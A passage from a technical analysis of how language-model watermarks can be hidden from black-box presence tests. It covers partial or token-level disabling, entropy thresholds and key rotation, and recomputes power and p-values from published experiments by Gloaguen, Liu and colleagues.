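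| 1/2 | 720 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 944 | 0.14 |

By this calculation, the test should usually miss the longer key when half the responses are unmarked. The 56 repeats occur mostly late in the run, because the chance of a match grows with the number of earlier marked responses. The running count therefore stays close to 1, 2, 3 and so on for most of the 1,000 queries, and the Mann-Whitney test finds little difference. However, the published median for this case is 0.001, not 0.14.

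All six diluted medians are lower than the formula predicts, while the two always-on medians for Llama-3-8B are higher. As a result, five of the six diluted medians are lower than the corresponding always-on median. For the longer key, the median falls from 0.004 with the watermark always on to 0.000004 with every fifth response unmarked. Removing marks cannot make a watermark easier to detect, so something else must have changed between the experiments.

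One possible cause is the number of queries. For the shorter key, the always-on median fits a run of just under 700 queries, while the diluted medians fit runs of about 1,200 to 1,850. Gloaguen and colleagues give 1,000 queries for the main experiments and no separate figure for the diluted ones. Whatever the cause, comparing the two sets of results does not measure the effect of dilution. Within the diluted set, the medians rise as expected when the share of watermarked responses falls.

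Here too, the repeats are better evidence than the p-values, because 56 repeats are suspicious even if the p-value is 0.14. An auditor can lower the p-value by sending more queries. Based on the expected counts, the p-value for the longer key falls to 0.05 at about 480 queries when the watermark is always on and at about 1,200 when it is on half the time. At the prices in the paper, 1,200 queries cost about 34 cents.

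### Cache-Augmented: a smaller gap between two proportions

Dilution affects only the second phase of the Cache-Augmented test, because the first-phase answers carry no watermark. If a fraction ε of queries is still watermarked, the share of plums in the second phase changes from q to εq + (1 − ε)p, and the gap between the phases shrinks from q − p to ε(q − p).

In the earlier example, DiPmark with α = 0.3 lowered the share of plums from 60 to 30 per cent. If half the second-phase answers are unmarked, the share is 45 per cent and the gap falls from 30 points to 15. A standard approximation for the number of answers per phase that gives a power of 80 per cent at the 5 per cent level is

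n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of plums in the two phases. It gives 39 answers for the full gap and 170 for the halved one. Fisher's exact test needs somewhat more. Because the gap enters as a square, the requirement grows by roughly 1/ε²: 1.6 times as many answers at ε = 4/5, 2.3 times at 2/3 and 4 times at 1/2.

The experiment used 75 answers per phase, which is plenty to detect a gap of 30 points but gives a power of only about 40 per cent for a gap of 15. The two medians near 0.05 for DiPmark are therefore expected. Detection is much stronger for the δ-reweight scheme because the watermark fully determines the choice. If the model would otherwise pick plums half the time, the full gap is 50 points and the diluted gap is 25.

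Collecting four times as many answers would raise the estimated price from 10 to 40 cents. The added waiting time is a bigger problem. With a shared cache that clears every 1,000 seconds, the second phase would take about 83 hours instead of 21. The first phase requires no waiting, so an auditor can save time by collecting more answers in it and fewer in the second. About 1,500 answers in the first phase and 170 in the second are as informative as 300 in each, and would shorten the second phase to about 47 hours.

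The DiPmark p-values rise between ε = 2/3 and ε = 4/5, from 0.0003 to 0.001 for α = 0.3 and from 0.0001 to 0.007 for α = 0.5, although they should fall because the watermark covers more responses. The one median above 0.05 is also higher than the always-on result implies. Halving the gap should turn the always-on median of 3 × 10⁻⁸ into roughly 0.006, about a tenth of the published 0.058. Dilution was probably not the only thing that weakened the test in that case. A less even choice between the two fruits would also have weakened it.

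### What a median p-value says about power

As with the always-on results, a median p-value below 0.05 guarantees only that the test rejected "no watermark" in at least half of the runs. Gloaguen and colleagues published rejection rates for the always-on experiments but not for those that switched the watermark off for some queries.

A median p-value can hide many failed detections, as the always-on results for Llama-3-8B show. With δ = 4, γ = 0.5 and a context of one token, the Red-Green test had a median p-value of 0.000 but rejected in only 82 per cent of runs at the 5 per cent level and 76 per cent at the 1 per cent level. With equal numbers of runs for each of the five watermark keys, the test could fail on every run for two keys and the median would still be 0.000. The diluted experiment also had a median of 0.000 in this setting.

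For the Cache-Augmented test, a rough conversion is possible. If the runs differ only through sampling noise, the standardised difference between the two phases varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 1. A median p-value then corresponds to a definite power at the 5 per cent level:

| Watermark | Marked share | Median p-value | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPmark, α = 0.3 | 4/5 | 0.001 | 91% |
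| DiPmark, α = 0.5 | 4/5 | 0.007 | 77% |
| DiPmark, α = 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.028 | 59% |
| DiPmark, α = 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.058 | 48% |

These figures are probably too high. For Llama-2-13B with α = 0.3 and the watermark always on, the same conversion gives a rejection rate of 66 per cent, but the published rate is 56 per cent. On Llama-3-8B, the test found DiPmark in 98 to 100 per cent of runs when the watermark was always on, but it finds it in only about half when every second response is unmarked. That makes the test unreliable in this case, although a larger sample would restore most of the lost power.

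With the shorter key, the median p-values are so low that the Fixed-Sampling test clearly has power. With the longer key and half the responses unmarked, its power depends on whether the correct median is the published 0.001 or the 0.14 that 1,000 queries should give.

### Smaller marked shares and other schedules

The experiment left at most one response in two unmarked, but a provider could go further. If only one response in ten carried the watermark, the two Red-Green shifts in the example would be about +0.2 and −0.1, well below the limit for a flag. The Fixed-Sampling test would produce about 983 distinct responses in 1,000 with the shorter key and 998 with the longer one. The Cache-Augmented test would need about 100 times as many answers. All three tests would usually fail at their published sample sizes. The drawback for the provider is that nine responses in ten would have no watermark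 for keyed detection to find.

An auditor could exploit a fixed schedule. If the provider counts each user's queries separately and leaves the watermark off every second one, the auditor can sort the answers by position. In the Cache-Augmented test, either the 75 odd-numbered or the 75 even-numbered second-phase answers would then show the full gap. The auditor would have to guess the schedule and correct the p-value for the number of guesses. Choosing the unmarked responses at random would remove this weakness without changing the expected results of the ordinary tests.

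All of these calculations assume that the auditor's queries receive the watermark as often as everybody else's. But the tests rely on unusual, repetitive prompts, and a provider that recognised them could switch the watermark off for those queries alone. Its overall marked share would stay close to 1 while the auditor's fell to zero, and more queries would not help. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test such a filter, but they acknowledge that more sophisticated modifications could weaken or break their tests.

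## Switching the watermark off for random tokens

A provider that leaves whole responses unmarked gives up all the keyed evidence in them. Skipping single tokens costs it much less, and against the Fixed-Sampling test it hides the watermark better. In another experiment on Llama-3-8B, Gloaguen and colleagues kept a Fixed-Sampling watermark on for every response but made the software skip each token with a fixed probability of 1, 2 or 5 per cent. The model drew a skipped token with fresh random numbers instead of the secret sequence. The marked share ε is therefore a share of tokens here: 0.99, 0.98 or 0.95. The Fixed-Sampling test gave these p-values:

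| Tokens unmarked | Key length 256 | Key length 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵⁹ | 0.0004 |
| 2% | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.0007 | 0.65 |

With the shorter key, the test still detects the watermark in all three cases. With the longer key, it barely succeeds when 2 per cent of tokens are skipped and fails at 5 per cent. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the tests "still remain effective" for a reasonable percentage of skipped tokens. They report one p-value per setting and no rejection rates, so the table cannot show how often the test would succeed.

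This experiment covered only Fixed-Sampling watermarks, because random skipping has little effect on the other two tests. Those tests use only one word from each response, the choice of fruit. Switching the watermark off for that word 5 per cent of the time is much the same as leaving 5 per cent of responses unmarked, a smaller share than any in the previous experiment.

### Why one token in twenty is enough

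The Fixed-Sampling test depends on responses that reuse a starting point in the secret sequence. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) argues that any finite supply of keys makes reuse inevitable over many responses. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that, because of the birthday paradox, the number of responses before the first reuse grows only with the square root of the key length. On average, the first reuse comes after only about 20 responses with a key of length 256 and about 57 with a key of length 2,048.

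Two responses from the same starting point are certain to match only if the software marked every token in both. A response of 50 tokens has no skipped token with probability ε⁵⁰. Applying the earlier formula for distinct responses to the fully marked ones alone gives the repeats to expect in 1,000 queries:

| Tokens unmarked | Chance that a response is fully marked | Fully marked responses | Repeats, key 256 | Repeats, key 2,048 |
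|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 | 749 | 209 |
| 1% | 0.605 | 605 | 373 | 81 |
| 2% | 0.364 | 364 | 170 | 30 |
| 5% | 0.077 | 77 | 10 | 1 or 2 |

When the watermark is switched off for 5 per cent of tokens, a 50-token response still carries it on 47 or 48 tokens on average, but nearly all the repeats disappear. A response is intact only if the watermark stays on for all 50 tokens, which is unlikely, and a repeat requires two intact responses, so that small probability is squared.

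These counts are lower bounds, because a token chosen with the watermark off is often the same one the watermark would have produced. If four fruits have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, a fresh draw picks the same fruit as the secret sequence with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30 per cent. When one word has a probability of 99.7 per cent, the fresh draw almost always matches.

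Kuditipudi and colleagues measured "watermark potential", which is one minus the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it produced. It was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, which both continued news text, and 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, which answered instructions. On average, a fresh draw would therefore match the original token about 33, 41 and 72 per cent of the time, respectively.

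Nobody has published the corresponding figure for Llama-3-8B on the story prompt, but one half is a reasonable guess. The next table puts the expected counts into the standard formula for the Mann-Whitney test, once on the assumption that every skipped token changes and once on the assumption that half do:

| Key length | Tokens unmarked | Predicted p-value, all change | Predicted p-value, half change | Published p-value |
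|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1% | 4 × 10⁻²⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 256 | 2% | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 256 | 5% | 0.78 | 0.002 | 0.0007 |
| 2,048 | 1% | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 2,048 | 2% | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2,048 | 5% | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

With a single guessed number, all six predictions come close to the published results. The fit suggests that this experiment, unlike the one with unmarked responses, used 1,000 queries. Leaving even 1 per cent of tokens unmarked makes the watermark substantially harder to detect than the formula predicts for one that is always on.

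### What happens after the first changed word

A changed word usually alters the words after it, even if the software marks all of them. In a Fixed-Sampling scheme the secret number for a token depends on its position, but the model's probabilities depend on the text so far. In the earlier example, the software picks pears when u is 0.65. Suppose a different word earlier in the sentence shifts the probabilities of apples, pears, plums and figs to 30, 25, 30 and 15 per cent. The running totals become 0.3, 0.55, 0.85 and 1, so the software picks plums for the same u. The probabilities for the next word then depend on a text that contains plums instead of pears, so the two versions usually continue to differ.

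The test doesn't measure how much two responses have in common. It counts a response as new whether it first differs at the first token or the fiftieth. Much of the evidence that the test loses at 5 per cent is therefore still there in the long openings that responses share.

### Sending more queries

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that an auditor can compensate by sending more queries, and cite their simulation, where the test's power rises sharply before the number of queries reaches the key length. The simulation assumes that an unwatermarked model never gives the same response twice, and that a watermarked model has one possible response for each starting point in the key and picks among them at random.

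The simulation did not include skipped tokens, but it can easily be extended to cover them. Let q be the probability that a response comes out exactly as the secret sequence alone would have produced it. Two responses then match with a probability of about q²/n_key instead of 1/n_key, so detection is roughly as hard as for a fully marked model with a key of length n_key/q². With 5 per cent of tokens skipped and half of those changed, q is 0.28. The key of length 2,048 then behaves like one of length 26,000 or so, and the key of length 256 like one of about 3,200.

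On that basis, the expected p-value for the longer key falls to 0.05 at about 2,600 queries, which cost about 75 cents at the paper's prices. If every skipped token changed, the auditor would need about 15,000 queries, costing a little over four dollars. An auditor could afford either, so the test fails at 5 per cent because the standard sample size is too small.

As with unmarked responses, the repeats are better evidence than the p-value. A p-value of 0.65 corresponds to between 15 and 20 repeats among the 1,000 responses, whereas the model almost never repeats itself without a watermark.

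No one has tested any of this on a commercial model known to carry a watermark. Desyatirikov did not run the Fixed-Sampling test in the audit of Claude.

### Asking for shorter responses

A shorter response is less likely to contain a changed token. If 5 per cent of tokens are unmarked and half of those change, the probability q that a response contains no changed token rises from 0.28 at 50 tokens to 0.53 at 25 and 0.78 at 10, so skipping the watermark has little effect on ten-token responses.

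Unfortunately, an unwatermarked model also repeats itself when its responses are short. Gloaguen and colleagues describe this with a formula in which n queries with responses of t tokens produce about n·exp(−αt) repeats, where α depends on the model and the temperature. Suppose that an unwatermarked model repeats itself once in 1,000 responses of 50 tokens. The formula then fixes the number at other lengths, and the repeats due to a watermark with a key of length 2,048 follow from q:

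| Tokens per response | Repeats due to the watermark | Repeats without a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 1 |
| 25 | 63 | 32 |
| 10 | 130 | 251 |

Halving the length triples the signal but multiplies the background by 32. At ten tokens the background is larger than the signal, and an auditor can't subtract the background without access to an unwatermarked copy of the model.

For some models, the responses cannot be shortened. A temperature of 0.4 required about 200 tokens. If that figure was for 1,000 queries, the formula implies that 50-token responses would produce about 180 repeats even without a watermark. Claude 3 required 75 tokens, and at that length the 19 repeats in the example would fall to about 5. The drop would be somewhat smaller in practice, because a model that varies its wording less also reproduces more of the skipped tokens.

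### Comparing openings instead of whole responses

Counting distinct 25-token openings in a set of longer responses is no better than requesting only 25 tokens. However, having longer responses also lets the auditor measure how quickly matches disappear as more tokens are compared, and a watermark should be noticeable in that rate.

If the watermark skips 5 per cent of tokens and half of those change as a result, two responses from the same starting point have about a 5 per cent chance of diverging at each further token. They agree on average for the first 19 tokens. Two unrelated responses have roughly an even chance of diverging at each token, so most do so almost immediately, though a few share a stock opening that the model often uses. Among 1,000 responses there are 499,500 pairs, of which about 244 share a starting point if the key has length 2,048. About 147 of those should agree for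 at least 10 tokens, 89 for at least 20 and 19 for all 50. A count of matches that declines this slowly would be hard to explain without a watermark. The auditor would still need to know roughly how fast the count declines for an unwatermarked model, and Gloaguen and colleagues did not try such a test.

Liu and colleagues had already built a presence test on a related idea. Their prompt asks for a sentence that begins with a random letter, a random number word and a random animal, and then for the answer to a question, such as the name of a country with a large population. A typical response is "A one cat China". The test proceeds in three steps:

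1. Group the responses by their three opening words. Identical openings probably come from the same point in the secret sequence.
2. Compare the answers in one group with those in another. If there is a watermark, the two starting points favour different countries.
3. Repeat this with a similar prompt and check whether the difference between the same two groups points the same way. Without a watermark, the differences should be unrelated.

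For one Fixed-Sampling scheme, Liu and colleagues checked the assumption in step 1 and found that a given opening came from one particular key position in the vast majority of cases. Their test needs the special opening to detect Fixed-Sampling schemes. A simpler version, in which the model repeats a fixed string before it answers, works for schemes that take their randomness from the context, but on the two Fixed-Sampling schemes, both with a key of length 420, it gave scores close to those of unwatermarked models.

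They did not test selective disabling, but random skipping should have little effect on this method. The opening and the answer total about four tokens. If 5 per cent of tokens are left unmarked at random, all four carry the watermark in 81 per cent of responses.

Prefix tests work because random gaps seldom fall at the beginning of a response, but a provider could put them there deliberately. Leaving the first ten tokens of a 200-token response unmarked would affect only 5 per cent of the text. If fresh draws agree half the time, two responses from the same starting point would agree on all ten tokens only about once in 1,000 times. Whole responses and openings would then rarely match, and the opening words in the test by Liu and colleagues would no longer indicate the key position.

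### What the provider gives up in keyed detection

Gloaguen and colleagues did not run keyed detection on the texts with skipped tokens. The closest evidence comes from Kuditipudi and colleagues, who tested how well their Fixed-Sampling watermark survives token replacement after generation. In 35-token texts with a key of length 256, they replaced a growing fraction of the tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. For their strongest variants, the median p-value stayed at or below 0.01 on both OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B with 40 to 50 per cent of the tokens replaced.

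The detector is so much more tolerant because it adds up evidence token by token. It aligns the text with the secret sequence and checks how well each token fits the number at its position. A token that has been replaced, or that the provider left unwatermarked, contributes almost no evidence but leaves the evidence from other tokens intact. The tokens after an unwatermarked one may differ from those in another response, but they still follow the secret sequence, and the detector does not need to compare responses. This assumes that the software moves on to the next secret number when it skips watermarking a token. If it pauses instead, each skip shifts the alignment by one place, which variants of the detector that allow for insertions and deletions can handle.

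The same paper gives a theoretical bound on the p-value that shrinks exponentially with kα², where k is the number of tokens and α here is the watermark potential. Skipping tokens multiplies the average evidence per token by ε, so a text must be about 1/ε² times as long to give the same bound. With 5 per cent of tokens unmarked (ε = 0.95), the text must be about 11 per cent longer, or 39 tokens instead of 35.

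Low entropy weakens detection far more. By the same rule, text with Alpaca-7B's potential of 0.28 must be 4.4 times as long as text with LLaMA-7B's 0.59 to be detected as reliably. In the experiment on Alpaca-7B, only about a quarter of the responses reached a p-value of 0.01, even though they were unaltered and had a median length of around 100 tokens.

The two costs can be set side by side. The table assumes a key of length 2,048, responses of 50 tokens and a change in half of the skipped tokens:

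| Tokens unmarked | Queries for an expected p-value of 0.05 in the presence test | Extra text for keyed detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | none |
| 1% | 670 | 2% |
| 2% | 940 | 4% |
| 5% | 2,600 | 11% |
| 10% | 15,000 | 23% |
| 20% | 660,000 | 56% |

A provider could get a similar effect from a longer key, but keyed detection time grows in proportion to the key length, whereas skipping tokens doesn't increase it. With a key of 10,000 entries, Kuditipudi and colleagues needed between 0.004 and 3.2 seconds on a laptop to compare one text with one key, depending on the variant.

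If 10 per cent of tokens are unmarked, the presence test costs a little over four dollars, which an auditor can still afford. At 20 per cent, the queries would cost about $180, but the main obstacle is telling the watermark's effect from chance. The watermark would cause fewer than 2,000 repeats among 660,000 responses, or about 0.3 per cent, and a model without a watermark might produce that many.

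## Watermarking only high-entropy passages, and rotating keys

Random switching leaves gaps anywhere in the text, so an auditor can usually overcome it by sending more queries. Two other designs make it harder to collect what most presence tests need, many answers generated with the same key and context. Entropy conditioning withholds the watermark until the text is so improbable that it is unlikely to occur twice. Key rotation changes the key between responses.

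### A watermark that nobody can detect without the key

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) start with a model that has only one possible response to a prompt. Any watermark would have to change that response, and an outsider could notice. They therefore measure how much chance went into each response by its empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model would produce it. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Ordinary entropy is the average of this quantity over all possible responses.

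The scheme generates a response in three stages:

1. Draw each token from the model's own probabilities and keep a running total of the empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches a threshold λ, store everything written so far as the seed.
3. From then on, feed the key, the seed and the current position into a pseudorandom function. It returns a number u between 0 and 1, which decides the next choice.

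The software makes these choices bit by bit. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits. If the model gives the next bit a 70 per cent chance of being 1, the software writes 1 when u is at most 0.7.

The detector has no record of where the seed ends, so it tries every possible opening of the text as the seed. For each one, it recomputes u for every later bit and adds ln(1/u) to a score if the bit is 1 or ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. On average, an unmarked bit adds 1 and a marked bit adds 1 + 0.69H, where H is the bit's entropy. A marked bit therefore adds an average of 1.69 if 0 and 1 were equally likely, and 1 if its value was certain.

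Like most cryptography, the undetectability theorem relies on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. It assumes nothing about the model or the text. It guarantees that no tester with realistic computing power can distinguish the watermarked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. This holds even if the tester can send any prompts, adapt them to earlier answers, and query the original model for comparison. The auditor in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments could not query the original model. The guarantee no longer holds once the key is public, because anyone can then run the detector.

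Christ and colleagues also show that every undetectable scheme must leave responses with low empirical entropy unmarked, so any such scheme has to disable its watermark selectively.

### Why the presence tests find nothing

The presence tests measure words that appear before a response has accumulated much empirical entropy. The next table shows how much has accumulated before each test's measurement, assuming that the model copies text from the prompt almost without error and that a story has two bits of entropy per token.

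| Test | Text before the measurement | Empirical entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Red-Green | A copied verb and digits | About 0 bits |
| Cache-Augmented | A copied string | About 0 bits |
| Liu and colleagues, fixed opening | A copied opening | About 0 bits |
| Liu and colleagues, random opening | A random letter, number and animal | About 10 bits |
| Fixed-Sampling | Up to 50 tokens of a story | Up to about 100 bits |

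With λ = 128, a typical value in cryptography, the responses in these tests would normally end before reaching a marked token. An auditor could ask for longer stories, but each one would have its own seed. The probability that two responses share a seed is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so even a billion responses would almost certainly contain no match, a level of protection that random switching does not offer.

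Because of this protection, keyed detection needs longer texts. The 2024 conference version of *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* gives theoretical and empirical support for treating empirical entropy as proportional to length. At two bits per token, the first 64 tokens of every response would be unmarked. In program code with 0.1 bits per token, the first 1,280 tokens would be unmarked.

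The published detection threshold is also very high. The score must exceed its unmarked average by λ√L, where L is the number of bits after the seed. With λ = 128 and two bits of entropy per token, the average marked text would need about 145,000 tokens to reach it. A practical detector could use a smaller multiplier. With a threshold of six standard deviations, or 6√L, the average marked text would need about 320 tokens after the seed.

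The seed is also fragile, because changing one word in it makes the detector compute the wrong numbers for the rest of the text. Christ and colleagues therefore describe a second version that chooses a new seed whenever enough fresh entropy has accumulated, so any unaltered passage that is long enough remains detectable.

Gloaguen and colleagues did not run their tests on this scheme. They considered it not yet practical, mainly because earlier evaluations had found it slow at generating text. The case against a presence test therefore rests on a proof rather than experiments. The proof also means a provider could not use such a test to convince an outsider that it watermarks its output. The outsider would need the key or access to the detector.

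### An entropy threshold for Aaronson's scheme

Gloaguen and colleagues added an entropy condition to Aaronson's watermark to test the idea in a simpler form. The original scheme hashes the last h tokens with the key to give every word in the vocabulary a number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. Suppose apples, pears, plums and figs have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and receive the numbers 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The values of r^(1/p) are 0.18, 0.48, 0.08 and 0.35, so the scheme picks pears. Over many contexts it picks each fruit as often as the model would, but the same context and probabilities always lead to the same fruit.

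The modified scheme works as follows for each new token:

1. Compute the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Add up −log p for the last h tokens, using the probability that each had when the software chose it.
3. If the sum exceeds λ and the response already has at least h tokens, apply Aaronson's rule.
4. Otherwise, draw the token from the model's own probabilities.

Here λ applies only to the last h tokens, whereas Christ and colleagues count from the beginning of the response.

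When λ is close to zero, the first h tokens of a response vary freely and determine everything after them, so responses to the story prompt that start with the same h tokens are identical. With a higher λ, the model also samples freely after predictable stretches. Responses with the same opening then begin to diverge, as they do with random switching, and a detector with the key can still use the watermarked tokens.

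The Red-Green test is different because its prompt makes the model copy a run of digits, which is so predictable that the sum in step 2 stays near zero. Under the entropy condition, the fruit is therefore never marked, however many queries the tester sends. Gloaguen and colleagues recognise that their Red-Green and Fixed-Sampling tests both depend on low-entropy text, but they ran only the Fixed-Sampling test on the modified scheme.

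Gloaguen and colleagues varied h and λ and measured the effect on keyed detection and on the presence test. For keyed detection, they took the median p-value over 100 completions of 200 tokens each, generated from prompts in C4, a collection of web text. For the presence test, they used the standard 1,000 responses of 50 tokens. Raising λ weakened both, but the presence test weakened faster. This makes the design promising for a provider that wants to hide its watermark, although the evidence is preliminary. The researchers did not evaluate how many texts the detector finds at a low false positive rate, how detection depends on text length, or whether the watermark survives attempts to remove it. They also left open how to design a practical scheme with a satisfactory trade-off.

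A context with an empirical entropy of λ bits has a probability of 2^(−λ), so an auditor must collect about 2^λ responses for each one that contains it, or about 1,000 responses at 10 bits and a trillion at 40. At two bits per token, however, a context needs about 20 tokens to hold 40 bits. A high λ therefore switches the watermark off almost everywhere if the context is short, while lengthening the context means that a single edited word spoils the evidence from the next 20 or so tokens.

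### Water-Probe: do two prompts shift in the same direction?

Water-Probe, a test by Liu and colleagues, challenges these designs most directly. It begins with a fixed or random opening and treats each opening as a stand-in for a watermark key. The test needs two questions with similar answers, so they used "Name a country with a large population" and the same question about a large area. In the fixed-opening version, they collected 200 answers for each of 50 openings, such as "Y three lion".

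For each question and opening, the test ranks the answers by frequency. It then subtracts the ranks under one opening from those under another. If India and China each rise one place between two openings and the United States falls two, the difference is (−1, −1, 2). If a watermark caused this shift, the second question should produce a similar one.

The similarity score is the average of

cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) = Δ₁·Δ₂ / (|Δ₁| |Δ₂|)

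over all pairs of openings, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the rank differences for the two questions. It is 1 if they always point the same way and should be close to zero without a watermark. Ranks make the score more stable than raw frequencies, especially at low temperatures.

Liu and colleagues tested nine open models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, using 10,000 samples per test at a temperature of 1. The average scores were:

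| Watermark | Fixed opening | Random opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Red-Green, three variants | 0.37 to 0.42 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Aaronson | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| DiPmark, α = 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| γ-reweight | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Fixed-Sampling, two variants | 0.03 | 0.42 to 0.73 |

The fixed-opening score for γ-reweight is the average of the nine published results. The paper prints 0.505, which is their sum divided by ten.

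With random openings, the test separated every watermarked model from every unmarked one. The highest unmarked score was 0.09 and the lowest watermarked score was 0.19. This separation is better evidence than the published p-values, some of which have millions of zeros after the decimal point. Liu and colleagues estimated the standard deviation from only three repetitions and then treated it as exact. They call a z-score above 10 high confidence. A z-score of 10 has a p-value of about 10⁻²³ under a normal distribution, but about 0.002 under a t-test that allows for three repetitions.

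Water-Probe can also find a Fixed-Sampling variant that defeats the test for repeated responses. In this variant, the key changes the probabilities but the software still draws the token at random, so one starting point can produce many different responses. With a key of length 420, the test by Gloaguen and colleagues gave a p-value of 1.0 at temperatures of 0.5 and above, even though every response was watermarked. Water-Probe's p-value stayed below 0.001. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, keyed detection had an F1 score of about 0.985. F1 combines the share of watermarked texts that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect. For a provider worried only about repeated responses, this variant is better than random switching because it marks every token and barely weakens keyed detection.

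### Unmarked responses make the shift smaller, not different

Liu and colleagues did not test Water-Probe on a watermark that is on for only some responses, but its effect is easy to derive. Let ε be the share of responses that carry the watermark, P the model's own distribution of answers, and P₁ and P₂ the distributions under two keys. The auditor sees εP₁ + (1 − ε)P under the first key and εP₂ + (1 − ε)P under the second. The unmarked part cancels in the difference:

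[εP₁ + (1 − ε)P] − [εP₂ + (1 − ε)P] = ε(P₁ − P₂).

The shift is therefore smaller by a factor of ε but points in the same direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so with unlimited samples the score on raw probabilities would not change at all. With a finite sample, the random error stays the same size while the shift shrinks. If D is the squared length of the full shift and v is the average squared length of the error, the expected score is approximately

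ε²D / (ε²D + v).

The always-on scores for fixed openings indicate how large v is relative to D. If sampling error is the only reason that those scores fall short of 1, the formula predicts:

| Marked share of responses | Red-Green | Aaronson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 2/3 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 1/2 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 1/5 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Liu and colleagues use 0.1 as the baseline for an unmarked model, so a Red-Green watermark on half the responses would be a borderline case. Restoring the original score would take four times as many samples. If only one fifth of the responses were marked, it would take 25 times as many, or 250,000.

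Two simplifications affect these predictions in opposite ways. Dilution does less damage than the table suggests if some of the shortfall in the always-on scores comes from real differences between the two questions, which it may. Ranking makes dilution more damaging, because a small shift may not change the order of the answers. Suppose India leads China by 50 to 30 per cent without the watermark and trails by 30 to 50 with it. If 40 per cent of responses are marked, India leads by 42 to 38, and the ranks show no shift.

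### Water-Bag: a key and its opposite

Leaving some responses unmarked weakens the shift, but keyed detection cannot find those responses. Liu and colleagues propose Water-Bag, which instead watermarks every response with a key drawn at random from a set. The set contains inverted keys, each designed to cancel another key on average. If a key changes the probability of a word from p to q, its inverse must change it to 2p − q. When the key and its inverse are equally likely to be drawn, the word's average probability in a fixed context remains p, so the fixed-opening version of Water-Probe has no shift to measure.

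γ-reweight always has an exact inverse, which reverses the order of the vocabulary, but a Red-Green watermark may not have one. In the earlier example with δ = 2, plums rose from 20 to 51 per cent, so the inverse would have to give them −11 per cent. A natural approximation is to swap the red and green lists. This works well when many answers are plausible and about half their probability is green, but less well when there are only a few fruits to choose from. If four fruits are equally likely and only the target is green, the target's probability is 71 per cent under that key and 4 per cent under the swapped one, which averages 38 per cent instead of the original 25. The Red-Green test might still detect such a pair, since the target's log odds shift by about 0.6. Liu and colleagues did not try that test on Water-Bag.

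They did run Water-Probe with sets of different sizes, counting inverted keys, and compared the results with keyed detection of 200-token texts:

| Measurement | 1 key | 2 keys | 4 keys | 8 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-Probe, fixed opening | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Water-Probe, three random words | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Water-Probe, five random words | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
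| Keyed detection, F1 on original text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keyed detection, F1 after rewriting by GPT-3.5 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Detection time per text, in seconds | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

With two keys, the fixed-opening score falls almost to the level of an unmarked model, but three random words work as well as before, probably because the opening indicates which key was used. If "A one cat" is likelier under one key than under its inverse, most responses that begin with it were generated with the first key, so the two keys' effects no longer cancel. With eight keys, the openings are less informative and the score drops to 0.16. That is still above the baseline of 0.1, but the z-score is 3.1, and Liu and colleagues count anything below 4 as no watermark.

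When the opening grows from three words to five, Water-Bag's detection scores fall for every set size, although Liu and colleagues describe its detectability as stable. The same change raises the score for Fixed-Sampling watermarks, from 0.23 to 0.44 with a key of length 2,048.

Rotating keys weakens keyed detection only when somebody edits the text. The detector must try every key and keep the best score, which gives unmarked text more chances to score highly. To keep the same false positive rate with eight keys, a Red-Green detector would have to raise its z threshold from 4 to about 4.5, and a text would need to be about 25 per cent longer to reach it. Unedited texts of 200 tokens score well above the higher threshold, but rewriting removes that margin, which fits the fall in F1 from 0.84 to 0.70.

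### Three unrelated keys are not enough

Rotation without inverted keys is much easier to detect. Gloaguen and colleagues drew one of three Red-Green keys at random for each response on Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, using both ways of deriving the green list. Their Red-Green test gave a median p-value below 0.0001 in every combination of model and setting. These p-values must be the plain share of shuffled grids that matched or exceeded the real one, because the more cautious upper limit the paper describes cannot fall below about 0.0005 with 10,000 shuffles.

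The three keys often have different effects on a given digit and fruit, but these effects cancel completely only by chance. Each digit therefore keeps its own average shift, which the auditor measures with 100 answers per cell. The typical shift shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of keys, to about 58 per cent of its original size with three keys, 35 per cent with eight and 10 per cent with 100.

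By this estimate, using 100 unrelated keys could shrink the shift about as much as leaving nine in ten responses unmarked. With the keys, every response would still carry a full-strength watermark, but keyed detection at the same false positive rate would need texts about 55 per cent longer. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that using too many keys can create other vulnerabilities.

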